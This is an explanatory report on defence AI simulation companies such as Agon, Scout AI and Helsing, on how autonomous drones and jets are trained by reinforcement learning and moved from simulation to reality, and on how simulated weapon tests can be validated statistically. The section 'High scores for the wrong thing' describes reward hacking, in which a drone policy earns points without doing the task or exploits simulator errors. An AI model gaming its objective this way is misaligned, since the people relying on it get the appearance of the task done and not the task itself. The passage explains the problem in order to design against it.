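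Applied Intuition, Constant's former employer, is Agon's closest competitor in simulation. It became known for software that tests self-driving cars and later moved into defence, so it has years of engineering behind it and a civilian business that helps pay for the military one. Agon is building for defence from the start. Constant knows how Applied Intuition sells to European armies because that used to be his job.

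Scout AI, a Californian start-up, began with a foundation model called Fury, which it is developing to control unmanned military vehicles and trains by driving real ones. Developments Today's *A Defense AI Startup Moves From Pitch to Field Training* described vehicles crossing rough ground at an American base in central California, and reported that Scout wants Fury to handle supplies first and weapons later. Data from real driving is hard to dismiss as artificial, but it is slow to collect and covers only the ground and weather at that base. Agon can generate any terrain but has to show that the terrain is accurate.

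Scout has also disclosed more than Agon. According to Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare*, Scout at 18 months old had 34 employees and $11 million in contracts from the US Department of War, and had demonstrated a strike mission that its system carried out autonomously from start to finish. Its Series A alone raised $100 million, as much as Agon has raised in total. The two companies were selling different things in July, but now that Agon also plans to train foundation models, they are direct competitors.

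In 2025 Lockheed Martin, one of the world's largest arms manufacturers, announced its own arena, AI Fight Club, where teams from industry and government pit their AI systems against each other in simulated battles. The scenarios include coastal defence against a landing and reconnaissance from space, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin launches AI Fight Club to accelerate defence innovation*. Lockheed planned to finish the simulator by the end of September 2025 and hold the first contest by the end of the year. Chomsky's *Lockheed Martin launches AI Fight Club to accelerate development* reported that the company's own business units take part alongside its industry collaborators.

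### Will larger suppliers build their own?

Agon is betting that defence AI needs a specialised simulator. In The Next Web's summary of the reasoning, developers should build defence environments for defence, just as they build game engines for games. That is sensible, but Lockheed's simulator is specialised for defence too. The reasoning doesn't explain why a weapons maker should use an independent company's simulator when it could build its own.

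At least one European supplier could train a combat AI in simulation before Agon existed. The Times (2025) described a simulated dogfight in which an AI system from Helsing, a German-British defence company, shot down two professional pilots within five minutes. Helsing's developers said the system had picked up a career's worth of air combat training in hours. This was one contest, as told by a newspaper and the company that made the system, and it does not show how the AI would fly a real jet. Nexithon Technologies similarly argued that Anduril, Rheinmetall and Lockheed Martin do not need another company to tell them how to test a drone.

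An independent simulator could still win if it contained far more scenarios than any one manufacturer could create. Agon's backers argue that each partner adds new scenarios, which makes the arena more useful to the next customer. But the most valuable scenarios are likely to be secret. According to The Next Web, Agon also promises countries a secure place to train systems on their own confidential data. A country that chooses Agon for this reason will not want its data to improve a foreign competitor's drone.

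A representative of Striveworks, an American company that builds AI for national security customers, told S&P Global (2026) that a model trained on top-secret data normally stays at that level of secrecy, and that developers often train a model on less sensitive data first, then refine it with secret material in a secure setting. Agon could organise its arena in a similar way, with a common library for everyone and private scenarios for each customer. Only the common library would then grow with every new partner, and it would probably be the easiest part for a large supplier to copy.

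Nexithon Technologies also argued that governments prefer to spend money on hardware. It contrasted the $70 million invested in Agon with a $405 million order that AeroVironment, an American drone and laser manufacturer, won in November for lasers that shoot down drones. The comparison is not quite fair, since one sum is an investment and the other is a sale. A better example from the same article is the Pentagon's competition for anti-drone lasers and similar weapons. Seven teams will fire at real targets in Utah in mid-December, and those that do well may receive purchase orders. A simulator could help a team prepare, but any order would depend on the team's performance in the live firing.

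Agon's best potential customers are probably governments and smaller manufacturers that cannot afford their own simulator. A ministry comparing several companies' drones has good reason not to test them in an arena owned by one of those companies. This is a stronger argument for Agon than the comparison with game engines, but it depends on Agon staying neutral, and selling models puts that at risk.

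The British government has also started its own secure platform, announced in *Launching the AI Model Arena*, where suppliers can test their AI models on military tasks and show the results to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and with NSSIF, which now also owns shares in Agon. Nexithon Technologies argued that Agon's future depends on whether a procurement office ever makes results from a simulated arena a formal requirement. If the Ministry of Defence did so, it could ask for tests in Agon's arena or expand its own.

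## How are autonomous systems trained in simulation, and does the training carry over?

A simulated arena is useful for training only if what a machine learns there still works outside it. Most of the public evidence comes from small racing drones, because a race has a clear result and a crash is cheap. The rest comes from a few trials with fighter jets. Nearly all of these projects used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn a higher score become more likely.

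### The training loop

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, is a good example because its makers published most of the details. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was trained to fly through seven square gates in the right order. Swift's policy, the part that turns what the drone senses into what it does next, is a small neural network with roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the drone crashes almost at once. Training then repeats the same five steps millions of times.

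1. **State.** The simulator keeps a complete description of the simulated drone, including its position, speed, rotation and motor speeds.
2. **Observation.** The policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the last action. A real drone has to work much of this out from a camera and motion sensors, so the observation can be wrong even though the state is exact.
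3. **Action.** The policy produces four numbers: the total thrust, and how fast the drone should turn around each of its three axes. The simulator then calculates where the drone will be a moment later.
4. **Reward.** The drone earns points for getting closer to the gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly. It loses 5 points for a crash, which also ends the attempt.
5. **Update.** After many such steps, the training software adjusts the policy so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and the others less likely.

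The expectation in the last step comes from a second neural network, the critic, which predicts how many points the drone will earn from its current situation. Swift needs it only during training, so the researchers could give the critic the exact state.

The drone shouldn't simply take whatever earns the most points right now, because a fast approach to one gate can make it hit the next. Training therefore tries to maximise the return, which adds up all future rewards but counts later ones for less:

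return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The same policy can earn different returns by chance, so the goal of training is the highest average return over many attempts.

Suppose a fast line earns 1 point on each of three steps and then loses 5 in a crash on the fourth, while a slower line earns 0.8 points on each of four steps. If γ is 0.9, the fast line has a return of about −0.9 and the slow line about 2.8, so the drone learns to fly the slow one. If γ is 0.3, the crash barely reduces the return, and the fast line has the higher return, at about 1.3 compared with 1.1. Real drones make dozens of decisions a second, so designers normally choose γ very close to 1.

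### Ten thousand hours of practice in an hour

A small racing drone needs a fresh battery every few minutes, and a bad crash can destroy it. A simulated drone has neither problem, and one thousand copies running at ten times real speed would collect 10,000 hours of practice every hour, or almost 14 months of nonstop flying.

Real projects get a similar benefit from ordinary hardware. Kaufmann's team simulated 100 drones at once and completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on a single workstation. Helsing (2025) claims much more for Centaur, its AI for air combat, saying it gains "decades" of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. Two decades in a day would be about 7,300 times real speed, equivalent to 730 copies each running at ten times real speed.

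But 10,000 simulated hours are less useful than 10,000 real ones, because all the copies fly in the same simulator and are trained with the same errors. If the simulator makes air resistance 10% too high, the drone will brake too late at a real gate. More practice will not fix this and can make it worse, since the policy adapts to the simulator's errors. The simulated hours are also repetitive, as the drone passes the same gates again and again. Unexpected problems appear only if somebody has programmed them. For example, a team at Delft University of Technology found that the flexible camera mount on its racing drone shifted after impacts and repairs, which a simulator would not reproduce unless its designers had thought to include it.

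### Closing the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and in the real world. For Swift, the gap had two main causes. A real drone does not move exactly like the simulated one, and real sensors give a noisy estimate of the drone's position. Races add a third cause, because real opponents may behave differently from simulated ones.

In domain randomisation, the simulator's settings change between attempts. The idea is that a policy that copes with many slightly different drones will probably cope with the real one, whose exact properties nobody knows. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied thrust, air resistance and resistance to turning by up to 10% and weight by up to 5%. They also delayed the drone's commands by up to 40 milliseconds, added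 errors to its measurements and sometimes hid its opponents.

This addresses the gap in movement and part of the gap in sensing, but usually reduces speed. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes six policies that the Delft team trained for a 2025 race. For the most cautious policy, the team varied most of the physical settings by 50%. It took about 23 seconds to finish the course and succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights. The fastest policy trained with less variation and took under 17 seconds. The two policies also had different scoring rules, so the variation explains only part of the difference.

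Randomisation also can't help with a problem that the simulator leaves out. All six Delft policies succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, and their simulated times closely matched their real ones. The simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator did not properly model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

Vision is especially difficult because a simulator has to produce convincing images as well as convincing movement. Swift and the Delft drone avoid some of this difficulty by using a separate neural network to find the gates in each image, so the policy works with a few numbers instead of the image. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a more ambitious system in which one policy goes from vision to control, and it calls the visual gap between simulation and reality "non-trivial". A battlefield contains far more kinds of object than a race course,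 and people try to hide many of them.

**Fine-tuning on real data.** Kaufmann's team used real flight data instead of randomising Swift's physics. They flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds while external cameras (a motion-capture system) recorded its exact position. They then compared the recordings with the drone's own sensor readings and with the simulator's predictions of its movement, added the differences to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

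They then tested Swift against three other methods in simulations, some with realistic air forces, some with realistic sensor errors and some with both. All four methods worked under ideal conditions. Under more realistic conditions, Swift completed the course every time, while none of the others, including one that used domain randomisation, completed a single lap. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was a little unfair because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensor errors, all three improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

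Randomisation can still work. Geles and Bahnam both later used it to train policies that flew real drones without further training. But they also needed real data. The physics in Geles's simulator drew on real flights, and Bahnam's team at Delft used recorded flights to correct the angle of its camera after a crash.

Fine-tuning can address errors in both physics and sensing, but only for the conditions the data covers. Swift's errors depended on the track, the drone, its sensors and the surroundings. The researchers warned that a change in lighting could make it fail, because its vision system relied on the course looking as it had during training. They also needed motion capture to measure the drone's true position. Without such a reference, an army that recovers the logs of a drone lost over enemy territory may never learn which measurements were wrong.

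A policy can also train through **self-play**, practising against copies of itself so that its opponents improve as it does. This addresses the third part of the gap, other people's behaviour. Geles's drones faced earlier versions of themselves in 75% of training rounds. In the rest, they faced opponents from a fixed pool of 20 policies the team had trained in other ways, four of which flew as fast as possible without reacting to other drones.

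The team used the pool because self-play can produce a machine that is good only against the opponents it knows. In one experiment, four drones trained together learned to avoid each other almost perfectly by taking different lines around the course. When each one raced copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%. Training with varied opponents raised that share to about 90% in races of four, but it fell to 56% in races of eight, twice as many drones as in training.

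Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, found that training against an opponent can also reduce the gap between simulated and real flight. Their drones' average speed differed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 for a baseline method. However, they found it hard to predict how a drone would do against a new opponent, because the result depended on what the opponent did.

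### High scores for the wrong thing

Even in a perfect simulator, a system can learn the wrong behaviour if its score is badly designed. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. Suppose designers give a drone 1 point for every metre it moves towards a gate but subtract nothing when it moves away. The drone could earn unlimited points by flying back and forth in front of the gate without ever going through it. Swift's score prevents this by subtracting as many points for a retreat as the drone earned for the approach.

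A policy can also exploit a mistake in the simulator. The air that one drone pushes down disturbs any drone flying below it. If a simulator left this out, a policy might learn to overtake by diving underneath its opponents, which would work in simulation but fail in a real race. Geles's team added an approximate model of this airflow to its simulator, partly to stop drones from learning to fly too close together.

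More often, the score is reasonable but leaves out something that matters. In 64,000 simulated races of four drones each, the policies that ignored their opponents came first more often than any others, but they crashed in most of their races. A designer who cares only about winning might still choose them, but not one who has to pay for the drones. Geles's team could adjust this balance by changing one number in the score, the penalty for flying close to another drone. A higher penalty made the drones safer but slower.

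Designers can check for reward hacking by measuring something that was not part of the score, such as how many drones finish. This is easy in a race but much harder when a system has to protect a building from drones, because a low count of reported attackers may mean that the system stopped them or that it failed to notice them.

### Fighter jets

The best-known military experiment began entirely in a simulator. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which AI pilots fought each other and then a human. An AI from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an F-16 instructor 5–0. *The Setup*, a web history of the field by Artificial Weapons, recounts the objection that the AI had solved a narrow mathematical problem and had not shown that it could fight in the real world.

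DARPA and the US Air Force then moved AI pilots to the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, AI flew the jet on 12 test flights in December 2022. The jet flew against simulated opponents. In DARPA (2023), a team member said that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that in 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, the first contest of its kind. The team first practised defensive manoeuvres, then flew the jets at each other nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The number of changes suggests that moving from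 the simulator to the jet took a lot of work, although some may have been planned additions.

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off but never had to, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. This is good evidence that the AI could fly safely near another jet, but not that it would win a fight. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the testing.

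Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab held a similar trial over the Baltic Sea in 2025. Centaur, which learned through self-play, controlled a Gripen E fighter and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The opponents were meant to be too far apart to see each other, so Centaur had to rely on sensor data. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The companies went from first plans to flights in less than six months, which is quick for a combat aircraft.

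Reports of the trial do not make clear how much of it was simulated. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reported that the companies conducted the first two flights "via a simulator", which may mean that a real jet faced a simulated opponent. Both Shephard Media and Breaking Defense reported that Centaur faced a real aircraft, a Gripen D with a human pilot, only in the third flight. The accounts also differ on who was flying. Helsing described "full machine control", while Shephard Media wrote that a pilot followed Centaur's commands.

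The team made the test harder by varying the starting distances, speeds and angles, and by switching off the data Centaur normally receives from command and control, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). The team planned to keep training Centaur on the recorded flights, so it evidently expected to learn something from them that it had not learned from the simulator. Helsing said Centaur already had "human-level capabilities" to control aircraft in complex missions, but neither company gave a score, and one flight against one real aircraft is not enough to test that claim.

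### Drones against champions

Drone racing provides much better numbers. The first autonomous race, in 2016, had a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, slower than a person walks. In 2022 Swift raced three human champions, each of whom had practised on the course for a week, and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Eight of its ten defeats were caused by collisions, four with gates and four with its opponent, whose position it did not track. It lost the other two because it was slower.

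Swift raced on a course that its makers knew well. The race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was closer to real conditions because the organisers chose the hall, course and drones, and did not allow motion capture or precise measurements of the track. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. The Delft team's system, MonoRace, completed the two-lap course in 16.56 seconds and reached speeds of up to 100 km/h. It won a knockout tournament against three human world champions.

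MonoRace's victory was slightly less one-sided than it sounds. None of the three humans it raced recorded a finishing time, presumably because they crashed, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either. It came third in a race between four drones because it had no way of avoiding the others. Staying in the air clearly counted for a lot, since another team reached the podium in several events with a drone that flew at no more than 43 km/h in the main time trial (*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, 2025).

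The Delft researchers also describe using a map of the gates and their known sizes to check and correct MonoRace's estimate of its position. A military drone might not have such a map. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, which covered the study's publication in October 2026, reported, however, that MonoRace flew without a preloaded map.

Minchan Kim, a human pilot and world champion from South Korea, won the final against an autonomous drone when the Abu Dhabi championship returned in January 2026. He beat a drone from a different team, TII Racing, by five races to four (DroneDJ, 2026). Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, described Kim as waiting for the drone to make a mistake and winning when it did. The Delft team, which had lacked collision avoidance the year before, won the main race between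 several autonomous drones.

The strongest published result of 2026 came from Geles's team at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind. They trained their policy for 27 hours on one graphics card, which equals about 46 days of flying at the 50 decisions per second that the real drones made. Without further training, the drones then raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift.

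| Race | Average share completed by AI | Average share completed by Schaepper | Best AI time | Best human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against the clock | 100% | 100% | 16.07 s | 17.11 s |
| One AI drone against Schaepper (5 races) | 100% | 53% | 16.28 s | 17.09 s |
| Three AI drones against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% | 16.64 s | 25.78 s |

*Three laps from a standing start, from Geles and colleagues.*

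Schaepper's main problem was crashing. When he flew alone with a flying start, his best time for three laps was 15.69 seconds, close to the AI's best. In the races he usually fell behind early and took bigger risks to catch up, while the AI flew just as carefully whether it was winning or losing. They raced only nine times, which is too few to establish how large the AI's advantage is.

The autonomous drones also had much better information than Schaepper did. Forty-two cameras around the hall measured the position and speed of every drone up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer did the calculations. Schaepper had only the video from his own drone. Geles's team wants to replace the hall cameras with cameras on the drones, but expects this to be harder because each drone would then see only some of its opponents.

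The AI Grand Prix, a contest organised by the weapons maker Anduril, also tested the step from simulator to reality. After a virtual qualifying round, the best teams had to adapt their software to real drones, with a final planned for Ohio in November 2026, according to DRONELIFE (2026). Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reported that thousands of teams entered and that a Czech team using a single camera and no GPS reached the top ten. However, the contest's *Official Rules* let finalists practise on the final course before race day.

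### How far does this support Agon's premise?

These experiments strongly support the idea that a machine can learn a difficult physical skill in simulation and then use it in the real world. Several teams have done this with different drones and methods, sometimes at the level of human champions. The results are encouraging for tasks that depend mostly on physics, such as flying through a narrow gap or landing in a strong wind. They probably also apply to part of drone defence, because an interceptor obeys the same laws of motion whatever the enemy plans.

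The evidence that training carries over is much weaker for fighting an intelligent enemy. A race has fixed rules and a course that everyone can study, and the drones are often identical. Schaepper could try to fly faster, but a real opponent can also do the equivalent of jamming the AI's radio, sending a decoy or moving the gates, and will try to hide which one is coming. The Gripen trial came closest to testing this when the team switched off the command data, but the team knew in advance that it would do so.

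Self-play is meant to invent opponents that no programmer thought of, but those opponents can use only the moves that the simulator allows. For example, self-play will not discover a new kind of jammer if the simulator does not include it. Somebody has to see the jammer in a real war, work out how it behaves and add it to the simulator. Thomas (2026) reported in *Synthetic and federated training* that, for this reason, militaries are increasingly considering ways to update drone AI in near real time.

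Agon may therefore find it harder to obtain fresh, accurate data than to build a fast simulator. Kaufmann's team needed only 50 seconds of real flight to correct Swift's simulator, but that data came from the same drone on the same course, with cameras tracking its exact position. Agon says it uses intelligence from current conflicts, which would be the right kind of source, but it has not shown that a system trained on this intelligence does better in the field.

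Agon's plan to train foundation models goes further beyond the evidence. Swift's policy was trained to fly one kind of drone around one course, and the other racing policies were similarly specialised. A foundation model would have to work on many machines and in many places, including some that its developers had never simulated. The racing results do not show that this is possible, though it may be, since AI models in other fields have become much more general.

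## What can a simulated test prove?

Agon also wants customers to test their machines in its simulator, which requires more accuracy than training. A drone trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator may still fly well, and its makers will find out when they fly it outside. But a customer could decide to buy the drone based directly on a test result from the same simulator, so somebody has to check the simulator first.

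### Checking the simulator

The US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation, DoD (2024), divides the assessment of a simulator into three parts. Verification determines whether the simulator matches its developer's specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use.

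Engineers verify and validate the drone as well as the simulator, and the two can be confused. Suppose the specification tells a drone to turn for home five seconds after it loses its radio link. Verifying the drone means checking that it does this. Validating it means checking that soldiers need this behaviour, which they may not if the route home crosses enemy positions. Verifying the simulator would mean checking that the simulated link cuts out as the programmers intended, and validating it would mean checking that a real link cuts out in much the same way when jammed.

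A simulator can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The Delft racing team's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, so an official could reasonably accredit it for estimating speed but not safety.

In official US tests, a simulation must be accredited before the "runs for record", whose results go into the evaluation. Programmes on the Pentagon test director's oversight list can change this order only with a waiver from the director. DoD's manual for testers, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires the test agency to decide at the start how much uncertainty it will accept.

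The order matters because a simulated result, taken alone, shows only what happens in the simulator. If officials saw the scores first, they would probably judge the simulator partly by whether they liked those scores. Companies would defend the simulator or look for faults in it depending on whether their drones had passed.

The manual also bars testers from validating a simulator with data used to build or train it. If Swift's makers had checked their simulator against the 50 seconds of real flight they used to correct it, the simulator would have seemed more accurate than it was. Similarly, if Agon built its simulated opponents from intelligence on the war in Ukraine, it would need different intelligence to check them.

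The US Department of Defense gives the final decision on whether a simulated enemy is realistic to the Defense Intelligence Agency, not the developer. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone independent of Agon makes that decision about its simulated opponents. The American rules do not bind the UK Ministry of Defence, which has its own approval process, but they are public and show in detail what a military customer might ask for.

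### How many clean runs are enough?

Once officials have accredited a simulator, they can start counting failures. A drone that completes 3,000 simulated missions without failing may still have a failure rate above zero. If it failed once in every 10,000 missions on average, it would have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

If each mission fails with probability p, and the missions are independent of each other, the chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the highest p that could still plausibly have produced the clean record. They usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

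(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, p is 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the drone fails in fewer than one simulated mission in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in 20.

The calculation still works when some runs fail. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a formula for any number of failures. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%.

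The same reasoning applies to near misses. If the drone stayed more than four metres from every obstacle in 3,000 simulated runs, the formula in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) gives 95% confidence that it would do the same in at least 99.9% of further simulated runs.

All these figures hold only if each run is an independent sample of the conditions the drone will face. Three thousand flights over the same hill in the same wind are much closer to one test than to 3,000, which is easy to miss when the number of runs is large. A tester should therefore ask how the company chose its scenarios before asking how many runs it completed.

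### A gap that more runs cannot close

The 0.1% limit applies only inside the simulator. To say anything about the real drone, the tester has to allow for the sim-to-real gap:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. The real probability of mission failure therefore cannot exceed the simulated probability by more than d. If d is 5 percentage points, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below 5.1%.

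| Clean simulated runs | Limit in the simulator | Limit in reality if d is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

*Calculated at 95% confidence.*

More simulation cannot bring the last column below 5%. The US manual makes the same distinction between random error, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, and systematic error, which is unknown but constant. Agon's main selling point, its ability to run a very large number of missions quickly and cheaply, helps only with random error.

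The real drone may fail far less often than the 5.1% limit, since d counts every difference between the two worlds, including harmless ones such as the exact spot where the drone lands. Vincent and colleagues use a narrower measure that counts only shifts towards worse results. For a pass-or-fail test, it is how much higher the real failure rate is than the simulated one. They tried their method on a simulated four-legged robot, changing how uncertain its starting position was to imitate a gap between simulation and reality. The limits held as often as promised whenever the gap was within the allowance they had set. But the "real" robot was also a simulation, and they acknowledge that choosing the allowance for an actual machine may be difficult.

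*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) is more detailed, setting a separate limit on the gap for each state the machine can be in and each command it can receive. The limit could be small for a hovering drone and large for one in a fast turn. But the chances of error add up. If a drone's state consists of 12 numbers and the limit for each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 12%.

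The most direct way to measure the gap is to fly the real drone. About 60 live flights without a failure would show that it fails less than 5% of the time. That is a slightly stronger result than 3,000 simulated flights would give with a 5-point allowance, so in this example the simulation adds nothing to the proof. Simulation is useful instead for finding failures and for covering conditions that are too dangerous or expensive to create for real.

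### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare, according to Lipkis and Agogino's *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023). Stanford AI Lab describes three possible goals for a better search: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, or estimating how often failures occur.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A second AI controls the conditions the drone faces, such as wind, sensor errors and the moment when the radio link drops. Reinforcement learning trains it to make the drone fail, with a larger reward if the events that caused the failure were likely. Suppose it finds two ways to crash the drone. One needs a gust that occurs on one flight in 1,000 and an unrelated compass error that occurs on one flight in 100, a combination expected once in 100,000 flights. The other needs only a lost link shortly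 before landing, which happens on one flight in 1,000. The second earns a larger reward, and engineers would want to fix it first.

Importance sampling estimates how often the drone fails. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than they really are, then corrects the result for the change. If the drone loses its link shortly before landing in one run in 1,000, and crashes in 20% of those runs but never otherwise, its true crash rate is one in 5,000. Ten thousand ordinary runs would produce about two crashes, and an estimate based on so few could easily be wrong by 70%.

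Now the tester makes the late loss happen in half of the 10,000 runs, which produces about 1,000 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.002 of a crash. That weight is the real frequency of a late loss, 0.001, divided by its frequency in the test, 0.5. The weighted total is again two crashes in 10,000 runs, but the typical error falls to about 3%.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers both kinds of method, and researchers have since combined them with other shortcuts. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a fast statistical model to a slow simulator's results and uses it to predict where the next failures will be. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, recommends a similar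 sequence of finding the region where failures are likely, concentrating the tests there, and then certifying the failure rate.

These methods suit self-driving cars better than weapons. The weight in the example depends on knowing that a late loss happens once in 1,000 missions. A rare coincidence stays rare for a car, but an enemy who discovered that a drone was vulnerable just before landing would jam it then every time, and the crash rate would rise from one in 5,000 to one in five. For military systems, finding failures is therefore usually more useful than estimating how often they occur, and an arena with adaptive opponents could be good at finding them.

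### The link that flickers

The lost-link example also shows how a drone can pass all these tests and still fail. In this invented case, the simulator's programmers have modelled jamming so that the link is either on or off.

In all 3,000 simulated runs, the drone waits five seconds after losing its link, as specified, and flies home. Importance sampling reveals no faults when the link fails late, and adaptive stress testing reveals no moment when cutting it causes one. Then the army flies the drone near a real jammer, and the link repeatedly drops for three seconds and returns for one. Each return restarts the five-second countdown, so the drone hovers in place until its battery runs out.

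The software had passed verification because it did what the specification required. The fault lay partly in the specification and partly in the simulator, which did not include a flickering link, so the stress test could not select one. More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem, but a single live flight could have.

The programmers would then add flickering links to the simulator and repeat the tests. DoD calls this cycle "predict, live test, refine" and expects it to continue throughout a programme. The army needs new flights, preferably with a different jammer, to prove that the new version is accurate, because the programmers built that version using the flight that revealed the problem.

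The manual permits simulation where the real enemy weapon is unavailable or a live test would be too large or unsafe, but it warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. This is awkward for Agon because armies have the most reason to simulate the threats they cannot test against. One partial solution in the manual is to validate the parts separately, along with the connections between them. For example, engineers could test the radio against a jammer in a laboratory, and the navigation software on an ordinary flight with the link switched off.

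### Making live trials go further

If live trials are essential but expensive, it matters how many of them simulation can replace. The best recent figures come from civilian robots.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, matched each real test of a robot arm with a simulated copy of the same test. They then ran many more simulations and corrected the average:

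estimated real score = average simulated score + average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched tests

For instance, if a drone succeeded in 95% of its simulated flights but did 8 percentage points worse in reality on the matched flights, its estimated real-world success rate would be 87%.

The arm had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the team tested it on other objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 60 matched tests and 700 extra simulated ones, the margin of error around the average score narrowed by about 14%. The team estimated that simulation reduced the number of real tests needed for this precision by over 25%. For a more general robot model with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%.

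These savings are useful, but most of the real trials are still needed. Adding simulations also helps only up to a point. When the team allowed up to 50,000 extra simulations, its best methods stopped improving within the first 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the gap between the matched tests.

Simulation saved nothing in one case, when the team left out the starting position where the robot did worst. The correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05, so the simulated scores no longer predicted the real ones. The robot did well from all the remaining positions, and the simulator could not pick up the small differences between them. Weapons testing may have the same problem, because a machine should already be fairly reliable by the time officials test it.

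Matching is also hard outdoors. Even in a laboratory, the team had to scan the background, align the cameras and average each simulated test over 20 slightly different starting positions. To match a drone flight, testers would have to reproduce the wind and the radio interference as well.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that uses no matching. The tester starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets against a claim, such as "this drone succeeds half the time". If the claim is true, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. A tester who reaches £20 can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. The tester does this for every possible success rate and keeps the range of rates that were not rejected.

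The simulator is used only to set the size of the bet. If it predicts a 75% success rate, the bet multiplies the tester's money by 1.5 after each real success and by 0.5 after each failure, so the tester has more than £20 after eight successes in a row. If it predicts 95%, the bet is larger and five successes are enough, but a single failure would wipe out 90% of the money. A bad simulator can therefore waste real trials but cannot produce a false guarantee.

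This narrowed the range by about 52% on average compared with established methods. The improvement was about 32% with 30 or fewer trials, and only about 10% with ten or fewer. The tests included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for two of these robots, so they replayed old results and used large sets of artificial predictions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from betting well across many predictions rather than from realistic simulation.

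The 3/n rule for rare failures still applies to both methods. In Chen and Weng's method, the largest bet allowed against a claimed failure rate of p multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) after each success, so reaching £20 takes as many clean trials as the original formula requires. Even with a perfect simulator, 60 clean flights cannot prove a failure rate much below 5%. Simulation can make an estimate of a drone's usual performance more precise, but strong evidence that the drone almost never fails requires either many live flights or an assumption about the gap.

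### When the trainer also sets the test

Agon plans to train models in the same arena that it offers for testing. This can distort the results even if Agon does not cheat, because a model trained in the arena adapts to the arena's errors, and those errors are also present in the test.

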